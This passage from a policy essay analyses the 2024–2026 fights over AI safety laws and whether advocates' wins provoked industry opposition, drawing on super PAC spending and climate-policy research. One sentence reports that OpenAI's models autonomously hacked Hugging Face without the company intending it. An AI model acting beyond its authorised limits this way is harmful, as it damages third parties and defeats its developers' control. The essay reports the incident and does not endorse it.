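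The department appears not to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Its argument against Colorado would not work against those laws, since neither addresses discrimination. It would have to show that a state was unlawfully burdening interstate commerce or contradicting federal law, and WLF expects such cases to be long and difficult. The threat of losing broadband money does not seem to have deterred many legislators either. States enacted 280 of 1,539 AI-related bills in 2026, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026).

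### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the return of audits

SB 53 came into force on January 1, 2026, except for some provisions that start a year later. Its first test came in February, when Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own safety commitments. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute was possible only because the law requires companies to publish their commitments and lets the state penalize companies that break them. The law also requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, which gives legislators a regular occasion to strengthen or weaken it.

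The RAISE Act changed more. When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version dropped or cut several provisions, including outside audits, whistleblower protections and the original's higher fines. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Opponents therefore removed audits from both state laws, after Newsom's veto had blocked those in SB 1047.

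Illinois then revived the independent audit requirement, barely three months after New York had finished removing its own. On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Technology lobbyists fought the bill hard, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

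Mandatory audits had also gained support outside the states. In the spring, Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Biden on AI, jointly called for audits by independent bodies under government oversight. The FRONTIER Act would require audits nationally. Opponents had defeated the audit provision three times in eighteen months, but by the summer it was law in one state and under discussion in Congress.

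### The federal turn of 2026

The Week's *AI*, a digest of commentary on the White House's change of policy, quotes Tina Nguyen of The Verge on three causes of the change. Anthropic's new Mythos model was so good at hacking that it "spooked the national security apparatus". Other countries had started to write their own rules. David Sacks lost his job as the White House's AI adviser in March, which left the industry with one less ally close to Trump. The first two causes had nothing to do with American safety advocates, but Sacks's departure may have, because conservative critics had spent months blaming him for an unpopular policy.

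At the start of June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for federal agencies to review companies' most advanced models before release. Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis of national security, reports that the government can get access up to 30 days in advance and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

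Nobody outside the government knows exactly how the reviews work. In September a nonprofit sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. SB 1047's rules would have been public, and the Attorney General would have had to go to court to enforce them. The companies and investors who defeated that bill as too burdensome now face a system that can take a model off the market faster and with less explanation.

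In July, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, without OpenAI intending it. Members of Congress from both parties cited the incident when they introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Less than a year earlier, SB 53 had dropped a much milder shutdown requirement.

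On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The accord is closer to the voluntary promises that Biden obtained from AI companies in July 2023 than to Biden's executive order, because a company that breaks it faces bad publicity but no fine.

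In January the Justice Department set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In November it created another to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI misuse and to work with the White House's new Super Intelligence Force (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). The first task force has not been disbanded, so the administration is tightening federal oversight while still challenging some state laws.

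### How much of the reversal lasted

Less than two years after Trump revoked Biden's order, the government had restored much of the order's work on catastrophic risk. Federal testers kept working throughout, under a new name. The government regained early access to models in June 2026, about sixteen months after the revocation, backed by the threat of export controls. The new system is legally weaker because companies no longer have a standing duty to report their training plans and security measures, but it may be stronger in practice, since Biden's order never let the government delay a release.

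The sections on equity and civil rights did not come back, and the Justice Department has treated similar state rules as unconstitutional. The damage would therefore look modest to safety advocates who considered only their own issue, but civil rights groups that supported the same order lost nearly everything they had gained from it.

The original policy wins explain at most part of the recovery. A model that alarmed the security agencies would probably have prompted some response even if Biden had never signed anything. The wins may have sped up that response, since by 2026 the government had experienced testers and the largest developers were used to handing over their models. But Republicans might have acted sooner if they had not associated safety with Biden. Changing the policy took both an alarming model and Sacks's departure, and the gap might have been shorter if either had come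 earlier.

### Delays in Europe

Organized opposition can put AI safety rules at risk even without a change of government, as it did in the European Union. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it proposed postponing much of the law in November 2025. In July 2025, executives from more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

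The delay moved the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, including the most dangerous ones, stayed on schedule. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

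Colorado's law was also set back. In both Colorado and the EU, the rules affected were those that applied to thousands of ordinary businesses using AI to make decisions about people. Rules that cover only a handful of frontier developers did better in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. One likely reason is that far more companies had reason to object to the broader rules.

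## Did the wins cause the opposition?

In Colorado and Europe, companies fought rules about hiring and lending that had little to do with catastrophic risk, so some opposition to AI regulation would exist even if no safety advocate had ever asked for a law. People who took part in these fights disagree about how much the advocates added. Some blame them for most of the opposition. Others think it was inevitable, or that the advocates' successes only changed its timing and targets.

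### The argument that advocates provoked it

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, is the most developed version of this argument. He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that much of what it does increases its power, whatever its motives. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, favors people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants, and tries to keep some research and model weights private. He thinks it does more of this than most advocacy groups because its members judge actions by their results, believe time is short, and concentrate on persuading elites.

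Ngo then argues that the world resists groups that behave this way. Outsiders cannot check anyone's motives, so they look at who would gain power from a proposal. He considers this a useful precaution, because people often invent good reasons for doing what benefits them. To an outsider, a bill that sets safety tests for AI models can look like a plan to let safety advocates decide which models companies may release. His examples of resistance include criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial news stories about AI safety, and accelerationism. He also expects the struggle to get harder as AI becomes more important and people who are very good at winning power join in.

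Some later events fit this. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner published an investigation of a nonprofit linked to effective altruism that had placed fellows in government offices. Eight days later it published another, about tech donors who paid for a media fellowship. But the headlines were about money and staff, not laws. If Ngo is right, advocates would have met some resistance for placing fellows in Congress even if all their bills had failed, so his argument supports blaming the movement more than the wins.

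In the comments under his post, he applied the argument to open models. He wrote that accelerationists had united to defend open-source AI partly because safety advocates had attacked it, and that the accelerationists' links to Trump's movement might well lead to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. He called this "a massive own goal for AI safety" and blamed it on chasing short-term wins. He wrote this in the summer of 2024, and within months Trump had won the election and revoked Biden's order.

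Ngo's evidence that the wins caused the opposition is thin. He mentioned accelerationist flags that dared the government to "come and take" the chips used for AI, and libertarians he knew who had moved toward the accelerationists because of SB 1047. When another commenter asked for more, he said he had no evidence others could easily check, only impressions from being one of the few people with friends in both camps.

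He advised writing proposals that deliberately leave about a fifth of the problem unsolved, because trying to cover the last fifth provokes a disproportionate reaction. He also advised most people to ignore open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly argues that a ban on them is not worth the political capital now, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, which would give some warning of a dangerous one.

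Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that investors created Leading the Future in direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in legislation. Without Anthropic's efforts to advance those laws, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." With the word "necessarily", he claims only that the super PACs might not exist without Anthropic, not that they would not. Kovacevich used to run public policy work at Google, so he knows how technology companies make such decisions. His explanation also gives OpenAI's president a commercial motive, since Anthropic is a direct competitor and was gaining influence over the rules both companies would have to follow. But he leads a trade group that opposed SB 1047, and blaming Anthropic takes attention away from the investors who paid for the campaign.

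### The argument that it was coming anyway

Investors had enough money at stake to pay for a political fund whether or not anyone was worried about catastrophic risk. Suppose an investor holds $10 billion of shares in AI companies and expects strict rules to cut their value by 5 percent. Spending $25 million on elections is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such rules by 5 percentage points:

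$10 billion × 0.05 × 0.05 = $25 million.

These figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any kind of rule, including rules on copyright, chatbots for children or discrimination in hiring. States enacted 280 AI-related laws in 2026, and only three states have a frontier safety law. An investor who wanted to protect AI companies from state legislatures had many other bills to worry about.

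They also had a method to copy from the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake. Duhigg (2024), in *Silicon Valley's Influence Game*, quotes a person familiar with Fairshake who said it would help politicians who supported crypto and tear apart those who opposed it. Axios' summary of the article, *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), names OpenAI among the companies that were discovering how effective election spending can be. When the summary appeared in October 2024, more than ten months before Leading the Future launched, Chris Lehane, a strategist behind Fairshake, was already running global affairs at OpenAI.

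Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to both Leading the Future and Fairshake. Eth estimated from the announced budget that Leading the Future would be the second-largest single-industry super PAC, behind Fairshake. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* described the launch as the AI industry adopting the crypto industry's tactics, and predicted that the money would discourage AI regulation in general.

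In a later review of Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a reader accepts his facts but rates the post's value at zero. The reviewer argues that Americans have sorted themselves into parties so thoroughly that any issue that gets a lot of attention from voters and politicians becomes partisan. In the reviewer's view, only deep changes to the electoral system, such as proportional voting, could prevent this, and AI safety advocates cannot bring those about. Advocates therefore face a trade-off, because passing laws requires public attention, which divides the parties. Some people who accept this reasoning advise advocates to keep AI out of the headlines for as long as they can and pass bills quietly.

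Policy researchers have similarly argued that some defenders of open-source AI consider any licensing requirement morally outrageous, so a politer proposal with more concessions would have made them just as angry. On this view, advocates should expect some anger whenever they try to influence policy and should not treat it as proof of a mistake.

### Latent opposition

Levine, replying to a critic of the safety movement on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position between the other two. He argues that seeking influence "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there". In his view, the industry always had commercial interests to protect and disliked being held responsible for its products. He objects to the idea that advocates started the conflict because it assumes that an unregulated industry is the natural state and that any rule is an attack.

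Ngo and Levine disagree less than they seem to. Ngo accepts that Silicon Valley was already enthusiastic about innovation and had many grievances, and he notes that it quarreled with Democrats for a decade before organizing against them. But he thinks a movement forms much more easily when it has an enemy, and that without AI safety the same people might have followed someone like Vivek Ramaswamy, a Republican who opposes regulation in general and had no strong views on AI. Levine thinks opponents would have attacked effective altruists even if the movement had never sought power, because they choose whatever targets help them win.

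So the two mainly disagree about whether the opposition would have stayed unorganized without the safety movement, and for how long. If it would have organized a year or two later anyway, the policy wins sped it up and gave it its first targets. Bores is the clearest example of such a target. Weigel notes that he was nowhere near the front of the race when Leading the Future attacked him, so the fund chose him because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, not because he was likely to win. Without the act, the money would probably have gone to a different race.

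### Which came first

A win cannot cause opposition that is older than the win, unless people expected it. That makes dates useful for ruling out some explanations.

| Opposition | When | Safety push or win before it | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First e/acc posts | 2022 | None | No win caused them |
| Andreessen's essay and manifesto | June and October 2023 | Open letters on AI risk, spring 2023 | Advocacy may have contributed, but no win had happened |
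| Venture capital campaign against SB 1047 | Summer 2024 | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | The bill caused the campaign |
| Republican platform | July 2024 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | The order was the target |
| Vance's speech in Paris | February 2025 | The order, the AI Safety Institute, SB 1047 | All of them may have contributed |
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | SB 1047; RAISE Act passed, June 2025 | Either may have contributed, but so may the defeat of the federal freeze |
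| Sacks's attack on Anthropic | October 2025 | SB 53 signed, September 2025 | The law was one of his stated reasons |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | December 2025 | SB 53 signed; RAISE Act passed | Both may have contributed, but the order named only Colorado's law |

Accelerationism is older than any of the wins. Andreessen might have written his manifesto in anticipation of Biden's order, but he had already made much of the same case in an essay in June 2023. The open letters of that spring, in which well-known researchers warned about extinction and some called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, are a more likely provocation. The letters changed no law, so any backlash they provoked was a response to the movement's advocacy rather than its policy wins.

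The dates are hardest to interpret for Leading the Future. The RAISE Act passed in June 2025, the Senate removed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws on July 1, and the fund launched on August 25. Fortune (2025) presented the Senate vote as background to the launch. That makes sense, because the freeze would have spared the industry from fighting in fifty legislatures, and elections were an obvious next step after it failed. But the freeze covered laws on nearly every use of AI, so its defeat would have worried investors even if California and New York had never considered a safety bill.

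Eight weeks is also very little time to organize a fund of more than $100 million. The donors had probably started talking before the Senate voted, and perhaps before the RAISE Act passed. If so, the veto of SB 1047 or Fairshake's success in the 2024 elections is a more likely trigger. Both happened within about six weeks of each other in the fall of 2024, so the dates don't help in choosing between them.

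The dates weaken Kovacevich's explanation of Leading the Future, because Anthropic's most visible support for a state safety law came after the fund launched. Anthropic had cautiously supported the amended SB 1047 in August 2024, but it did not endorse SB 53 until September 8, 2025, two weeks after the launch. The investors may have seen the endorsement coming, and Anthropic had other ways to influence legislation.

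In one case there is good evidence of provocation, but it was the opposition that provoked the safety side. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* cites a New York Times report that safety activists, Anthropic employees and donors loosely tied to effective altruism had been discussing for some time how to counter Leading the Future. Public First grew out of those discussions. The people involved said when they organized that they were responding to Leading the Future, and they had not planned a network of this size before it.

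### What opponents say they want

Opponents have explained their motives many times, and they rarely mention catastrophic risk. Leading the Future's two leaders said the other side wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The group's stated goal on its website was to build "enduring infrastructure" in politics, which suggests its plans did not depend on any particular bill. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that with the wrong policies the United States could lose its lead in AI, and with it economic strength and national security.

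Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the same aim at the fund's nonprofit, Build American AI, which wanted Congress to regulate AI so that states would not each write their own rules. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), which reports a $25 million donation, also mentions the "growing patchwork of state rules." In written testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier complained that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development while America's rivals caught up.

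If these explanations are honest, safety laws provoked only a modest share of the opposition, because they make up a tiny part of the patchwork. But a company that mainly objected to safety laws would also have reason to blame the patchwork, since voters are more likely to sympathize with a complaint about fifty different sets of rules than with one about having to publish safety plans.

The network's later actions cast some doubt on its stated motive. It endorsed the final version of the RAISE Act, and Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315. A group mainly worried about different rules in different states had little reason to welcome two more state laws. The network may have cared more about how strict the rules were, in which case the push for stricter versions of safety bills provoked more of the spending than its leaders' statements suggest. Or it may have wanted better publicity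 after the attack on Bores went badly.

David Sacks gave a different reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI, and that he had started an AI super PAC of his own. If that was his real motive, the movement's message and funding provoked him, as Ngo would predict, and not only its laws. But blaming the movement also lets the industry avoid asking whether people dislike AI because of their own experience with it.

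Levine advises against taking any such statement at face value. He points out that Leading the Future accepted money from Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and then attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir. His caution is fair, but it applies to his own side too. People who fund or support AI safety may find it comfortable to conclude that the opposition was inevitable, because then advocates made no strategic mistake. Ngo worked for a company that safety rules would have bound, as several readers of his post complained, although he also wrote that the big AI companies seek power just as strongly.

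### Industries without a safety movement

The crypto industry built Fairshake without being provoked by any equivalent of the AI safety movement. In the 2026 elections, crypto groups spent more than twice as much as the AI groups on both sides combined. As of late June, according to Rogelberg, groups that opposed strict AI rules had spent $22 million, less than the nearly $28 million spent by groups that supported them. AI companies spent much less than the crypto industry despite being far larger. If safety advocates had provoked an unusually strong reaction, we might expect AI companies to have outspent other industries that felt threatened by regulation.

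But crypto companies were also responding to regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued several of the largest, and senators such as Sherrod Brown wanted stricter rules. Airbnb, which Duhigg also discusses, learned to campaign when cities tried to restrict short-term rentals. These cases show that an industry will spend heavily on politics without facing organized activists, but not that it will do so when nobody is trying to regulate it. The same is true of the Business Roundtable's forerunner, which executives founded in 1969 because they saw rising construction wages as a threat.

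Other AI regulation would probably have been threatening enough to provoke a similar response. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 without any of the support from safety groups that SB 1047 had. The law still drew a lawsuit from xAI, a federal intervention and years of industry lobbying. The European executives who asked for a pause were objecting to a law that the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before most of the American safety groups had lobbyists.

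### Places with and without early rules

Comparing states is more difficult. Leading the Future said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three have since passed frontier safety laws, which suggests that safety bills attracted the money. Ohio has not, but Sherrod Brown was trying to return to the Senate in the state's upcoming election, so its place on the list may have more to do with Fairshake's past opposition to him. In the 2026 cycle the network also spent in Texas, South Carolina and North Carolina, none of which has a frontier safety law.

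This is weak evidence against a strong link between safety wins and spending, because a member of Congress from any state can vote to override every state's laws. If SB 1047 led an investor to support a candidate in Texas, the comparison would wrongly count Texas as a place where safety laws had no effect. Stokes could measure the backlash against wind turbines in Ontario because the effect on voters vanished beyond three kilometers, but an AI law in California affects investors everywhere.

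A better comparison would use the state lobbying records that companies must file. A researcher could pick pairs of similar states, one with a frontier safety bill and one with only other AI bills, and count the AI companies' registered lobbyists in the year before and the year after. If lobbying rose equally in both, the safety bill would have added little. National campaigns would affect both states, so the difference between them would still capture the bill's local effect.

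### Estimating the provoked share

The most useful baseline for estimating the effect of the wins is a world where safety advocates asked for no binding rules between 2023 and 2025 but everything else stayed the same, including crypto money, Trump's election and hundreds of state bills on other AI topics. Nobody can observe that world, so the ranges that follow are judgments about how strong the opposition would have been in that world by the end of 2026.

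The early wins caused perhaps 10 to 30 percent of the accelerationist opposition. Accelerationist ideas, the best-known accounts and Andreessen's support all came before the first win. SB 1047 then prompted accelerationists to organize a campaign, with letters, lists of allied startups and contacts in Congress. Some of that would have happened anyway over other bills, because the investors wanted to fight any rule on AI models. The upper end allows for Ngo's impression that hostility to SB 1047 and to restrictions on open models drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out. The share would be higher if it included the effects of the open letters and of the AI safety movement's attacks on open-source developers, but those were not policy wins.

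**Partisan coding (25 to 50 percent).** A Democratic president signed an order with a section on AI safety, and his opponents promised to repeal it. This win gave the opposition a target it could not easily have found elsewhere. The inevitability argument does not explain this well, because Republican leaders attacked AI safety in July 2024 and February 2025, when few voters cared about AI. It better explains voters' views in 2026, when more of them cared about AI and the gap between the parties on regulating it widened.

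The early wins are unlikely to account for much more than half of the opposition, because Republican leaders had other reasons to oppose AI rules. Many disliked the equity section of Biden's order, and the party had long opposed business regulation. Technology investors also had reasons to support Trump that were unrelated to AI safety. Spokane Public Radio's *How Silicon Valley's new tech right has profited by aligning with MAGA* (2026) cites the journalist George Packer's finding that Trump's crypto wealth has grown by at least $7.5 billion since 2024. Sacks advised Trump on both AI and crypto, so an alliance formed partly over digital currency also shaped AI policy. If Biden's order had covered only civil rights and consumer protection, Trump would almost certainly still have revoked it, but Republican officials might not have started avoiding the word "safety".

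**Super PACs: 20 to 50 percent.** Two guesses determine this range. Let p be the chance that the same investors would have set up a large AI fund in time for the 2026 elections without any push for safety rules, and let r be the size of that fund compared with the real one. If S is the real fund's size, the expected size of the alternative fund is p × r × S, so

provoked share = 1 − p × r.

If p and r are both 0.9, the provoked share is 19 percent, and if both are 0.7, it is 51 percent. Values of p below 0.7 are hard to defend because Fairshake had just shown that the method worked, its strategist was at OpenAI, one of its largest donors was also the AI industry's most political investor, and states were writing hundreds of AI laws of other kinds. But values near 1 would mean ignoring both Kovacevich, who knows many of the people involved, and the network that investors built against SB 1047.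 The size the fund would have reached without the wins is even less certain, because a donor who had never fought a frontier bill might have given less or spread the money across lobbying and trade groups.

This range applies to the 2026 elections. The share would be lower over a longer period, since an industry this large would probably have had its own super PAC by 2028 anyway. Nearly all of the $8 million spent against Bores is attributable to the RAISE Act, even if most of the fund's total budget is not. The donors' messages to each other from spring 2025, if they became public, would narrow the range more than any poll or comparison of states could.

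## Do modest early wins provoke opposition or reduce it?

Even if safety laws brought forward some of the industry's political spending, they may also have made the next laws easier to pass. Inoculation is the idea that a modest early rule lowers later opposition, because firms adapt to it and the feared harms do not appear. Skeptics answer that a small rule mobilizes opponents without providing much protection. The same law can have both effects, calming the firms it binds while alarming investors who expect stricter laws to follow.

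### How a light rule could calm opponents

Before California's SB 53, a developer could only guess what a state safety law would cost. Once it has hired compliance staff, written a safety framework and set up incident reporting, it has paid most of that cost. A similar law in New York adds little cost, so the developer has less reason to fight it.

Once a law is in force, people can also check predictions about it. If opponents said it would drive startups out of the state, anyone can see a few years later whether the startups left. Regulators learn which reports are useful, so the next rule should be less clumsy.

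A firm that already complies with a rule may also want its rivals to have to follow it. Testing models before release puts a developer at a disadvantage against less careful competitors that release sooner, and a law requiring the tests removes that disadvantage. This can turn an opponent into a supporter, whereas getting used to a rule only makes a firm less hostile.

### What climate policy suggests

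Climate policy researchers call the deliberate use of such effects "sequencing." Political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues studied 54 governments that had put a price on carbon emissions before 2013. According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, nearly two-thirds had first adopted a policy that supported renewable energy, either by requiring utilities to buy a share of their power from renewable sources or by paying producers a set price for it.

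Meckling and colleagues summarize their explanation as "Carrots buy sticks." A carbon price faces Olson's collective action problem because its costs fall on a few well-organized firms. Support for renewables creates new companies and investors with something to lose, and they can then lobby for stricter rules on polluters.

Their count is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes only governments that ended up with a carbon price. To show that the earlier policies helped, researchers would also need to know how many governments supported renewables but never adopted a carbon price. Strong environmental movements may instead explain why some governments adopted both policies.

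*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four barriers to strict policy: its cost, the groups that would lose from it, agencies without the skill or trust to run it, and the loss of business to places that do nothing. An early policy helps if it lowers the barrier that currently matters most, so that a stricter one can pass.

Germany and California are their main examples. From 2000 Germany guaranteed prices for renewable power, which helped bring down the cost of solar panels and created manufacturers and investors who defended the program. When energy-intensive companies complained about their electricity bills, the government exempted more than 2,100 of them from some or all of the surcharge that funded the program. California's air pollution agency had decades of experience with smog before it took on climate change, so it already had expert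 staff and a working relationship with legislators. In 2010 the state's renewable energy companies helped defeat a ballot measure that would have effectively repealed its greenhouse gas rules.

*Starting low, reaching high?*, by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, found that individual policies in the European Union could also be tightened in steps, helped by cost controls and compensation for reluctant governments and firms. But Pahle and colleagues admit it is very hard to prove that an early policy caused a later one. They also warn that a first step can block the next. Some German renewable energy companies seem to have opposed a stricter carbon price because it would have replaced the support they depended on.

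The first AI safety laws differ from these examples in giving fewer people a financial reason to defend them. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the first climate policies should mainly build up groups that will support later ones, because at that stage there are opponents but no supporters. SB 53 gives almost nobody a financial reason to defend it. The AI Safety Institute did more to build support by giving companies free expert testing, and it survived a hostile change of government. Illinois's audit requirement may do more still, because auditors will earn money from it.

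Even generous benefits may not protect a policy once it is identified with one party. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is the hardest test of the theory, because its sponsors designed it partly to win Republican support. About 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts, according to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*. Congress still cut the law in 2025. The Spokesman-Review reports that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts expecting the most investment from one of its tax credits, and that all 17 voted for the rollback.

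*Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received the law's investments with similar counties that did not, and found no consistent electoral reward or punishment in 2024. One reason may be that voters did not know whom to credit. DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* describes surveys of more than 5,000 people in which 49 percent gave their governor at least some credit for clean energy projects and 41 percent gave Biden some.

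CSIS did find one vote where local business interests mattered, the House's 2023 vote on solar panel tariffs. The tariffs helped American manufacturers and hurt companies that installed imported panels. Most members followed their party, but each solar factory in a Democrat's district more than doubled the odds of a vote for the tariffs. CSIS suggests that a split within an industry lets politicians cross party lines without seeming to side with the other party. AI companies have been split this way since Anthropic backed SB 53.

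### Why a small rule might do more harm than good

Donors who fight a light law like SB 53 are probably worried about stricter ones later, and the theory of sequencing suggests they are right to worry. If advocates describe a light rule as the first step toward a strict one, opponents should fight it as hard as they would fight the strict one, or harder, because they can still stop it easily.

Leicht argued after the veto of SB 1047 that opponents are weakest at the start. If so, advocates who use that period to pass a transparency law cannot use it again to win audits or the power to block a release. This is a loss only if a stronger law could have passed in that period, and the veto is evidence that it could not, at least in California.

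A small win can also use up the public's interest. In 2009 a grassroots group called TheClean.org opposed the House's cap-and-trade bill because it feared that people would treat a weak law as a victory and stop pressing for more. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, use the episode to show that activists weigh this risk, and model when holding back makes sense.

The model has two rounds with an election between them. In each round a proposer, such as a governor, suggests a policy, and a legislator whose vote is essential accepts it if it is at least as close to the legislator's own ideal as the existing law. Whatever is in force after the first round stays unless both of them agree to change it in the second. If s is the existing policy and r is the legislator's ideal, a proposer who wants to go further can get as far as

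y = 2r − s.

Suppose higher numbers mean stricter AI rules and the existing policy is −2. A safety-minded proposer wants 10, and the legislator who must approve wants 0. The proposer can get a policy of 2 × 0 − (−2) = 2 today, or can wait. In the second round, after an election, the proposer wants either 10 or −10, and the new legislator wants either 2 or −2. These invented numbers give the following second-round policies.

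| Who holds power after the election | Policy after reform now | Policy after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and legislator both favor safety rules | 2 | 6 |
| Proposer and legislator both oppose them | −6 | −2 |
| One favors them and the other opposes them | 2 | −2 |

An early reform leaves friendly legislators more satisfied with the law, so they will accept less change later, and hostile legislators less satisfied, so they will accept a larger reversal. If the two sides share power, neither can change the law, and the reform survives. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when advocates expect gridlock.

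In the model, the cost of a policy to the proposer is the square of its distance from the proposer's ideal. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that friends will hold both positions, a one-in-four chance that opponents will, and an even chance of gridlock. The expected cost in the second round is then the same either way:

reform now: ¼ × 64 + ¼ × 256 + ½ × 64 = 112

wait: ¼ × 16 + ¼ × 144 + ½ × 144 = 112.

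Acting now is still better than waiting, because the cost in the first round is 64 instead of 144.

Buisseret and Bernhardt leave backlash out of their model by assuming that today's policy has no effect on who wins the election, whereas advocates worry that it might. With the numbers above and both rounds counting equally, waiting would become better only if a reform raised the chance of a hostile government from 25 percent to about 67 percent. If the second round counted nine times as much as the first, an increase to about 30 percent would be enough. People who think the most dangerous AI systems are still some years away should therefore worry more about backlash than people who expect them soon.

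The model also assumes that a law survives gridlock. This is true of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without anyone's approval, so the argument for acting early supports Biden's order much less than it supports the state laws.

Opponents of reform may also pass a mild version themselves if they expect the other side to win power and want to prevent a drastic one. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite a 1958 act by a British Conservative government that let people without hereditary titles join the House of Lords. Labour opposed the act because it would make the Lords look respectable, and a Conservative member of parliament later argued that such reforms had protected the Lords from abolition. An AI company that endorses a light safety law may have come to accept regulation, or it may be trying to prevent something stricter.

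### How long narrow wins last

Repeal is rarer than people in a political fight tend to expect. Economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Measures that pass with 51 percent of the vote should be much like those that fail with 49 percent, so later differences between them are probably due to the result itself. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed.

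Most of the catching up happened in the first few decades, as the losing sides tried again. Towns that rejected land-preservation measures between 1988 and 2012 often voted again soon, and about half of the second attempts passed. A narrow defeat therefore isn't always lasting, as SB 53 also shows.

Freitas-Groff found little sign that people changed their minds about a policy after living with it, or that policies built their own support. The better explanation was that salience, the attention voters and politicians give an issue, fell after the vote and nobody reopened the question. This counts against the theory of inoculation, which depends on opponents learning that a rule is harmless, but it still favors early wins because a law can last when people stop paying attention to it.

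AI rules may be less durable than this average suggests. Policies that attracted more interest after the vote were less durable, and public attention to AI has been rising quickly. Persistence also seemed weaker where legislators could bargain over the strength of a policy, because a bill that failed often passed later in a weaker form. And Congress can override a state AI law even if nobody in the state wants to repeal it. Freitas-Groff found suggestive evidence of a small backlash effect but looked only at later votes on the same policy, so the study provides little evidence on whether a win hurts a movement's other causes.

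If light laws last this long, a weak first law could also hurt the safety side. California could still be relying on SB 53's disclosure rules decades from now, long after the risks have changed. The law's yearly review makes that less likely only if legislators act on the review's recommendations.

### Comparing the three state bills

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were similar enough to compare and reached governors within sixteen months of one another.

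| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Shutdown ability, outside audits, ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Published safety plans and incident reports; fines up to $1 million | Outside review in the June 2025 version; final law close to SB 53, with fines up to $3 million |
| Main opponents | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI, trade groups, senior Democrats in Congress | Industry groups; David Sacks after it passed | Leading the Future and another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz |
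| Strength of opposition | More than 150 registered opponents | No senator and seven Assembly members voted against it | About $8 million spent against its sponsor |
| What followed | Veto, then a narrower law a year later | In force without amendment | Weakened by amendment; Leading the Future endorsed the final version |

The two California bills fit the theory that stricter rules provoke more opposition. SB 1047 was broader than its supporters' phrase "light touch" suggests. Dean Ball's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in Hyperdimensional, lists identity checks on data-center customers, whistleblower protections and a state-owned computing facility among the bill's provisions, and notes that the public debate covered little besides liability. SB 53 left out the features that had most alarmed developers, and it passed easily.

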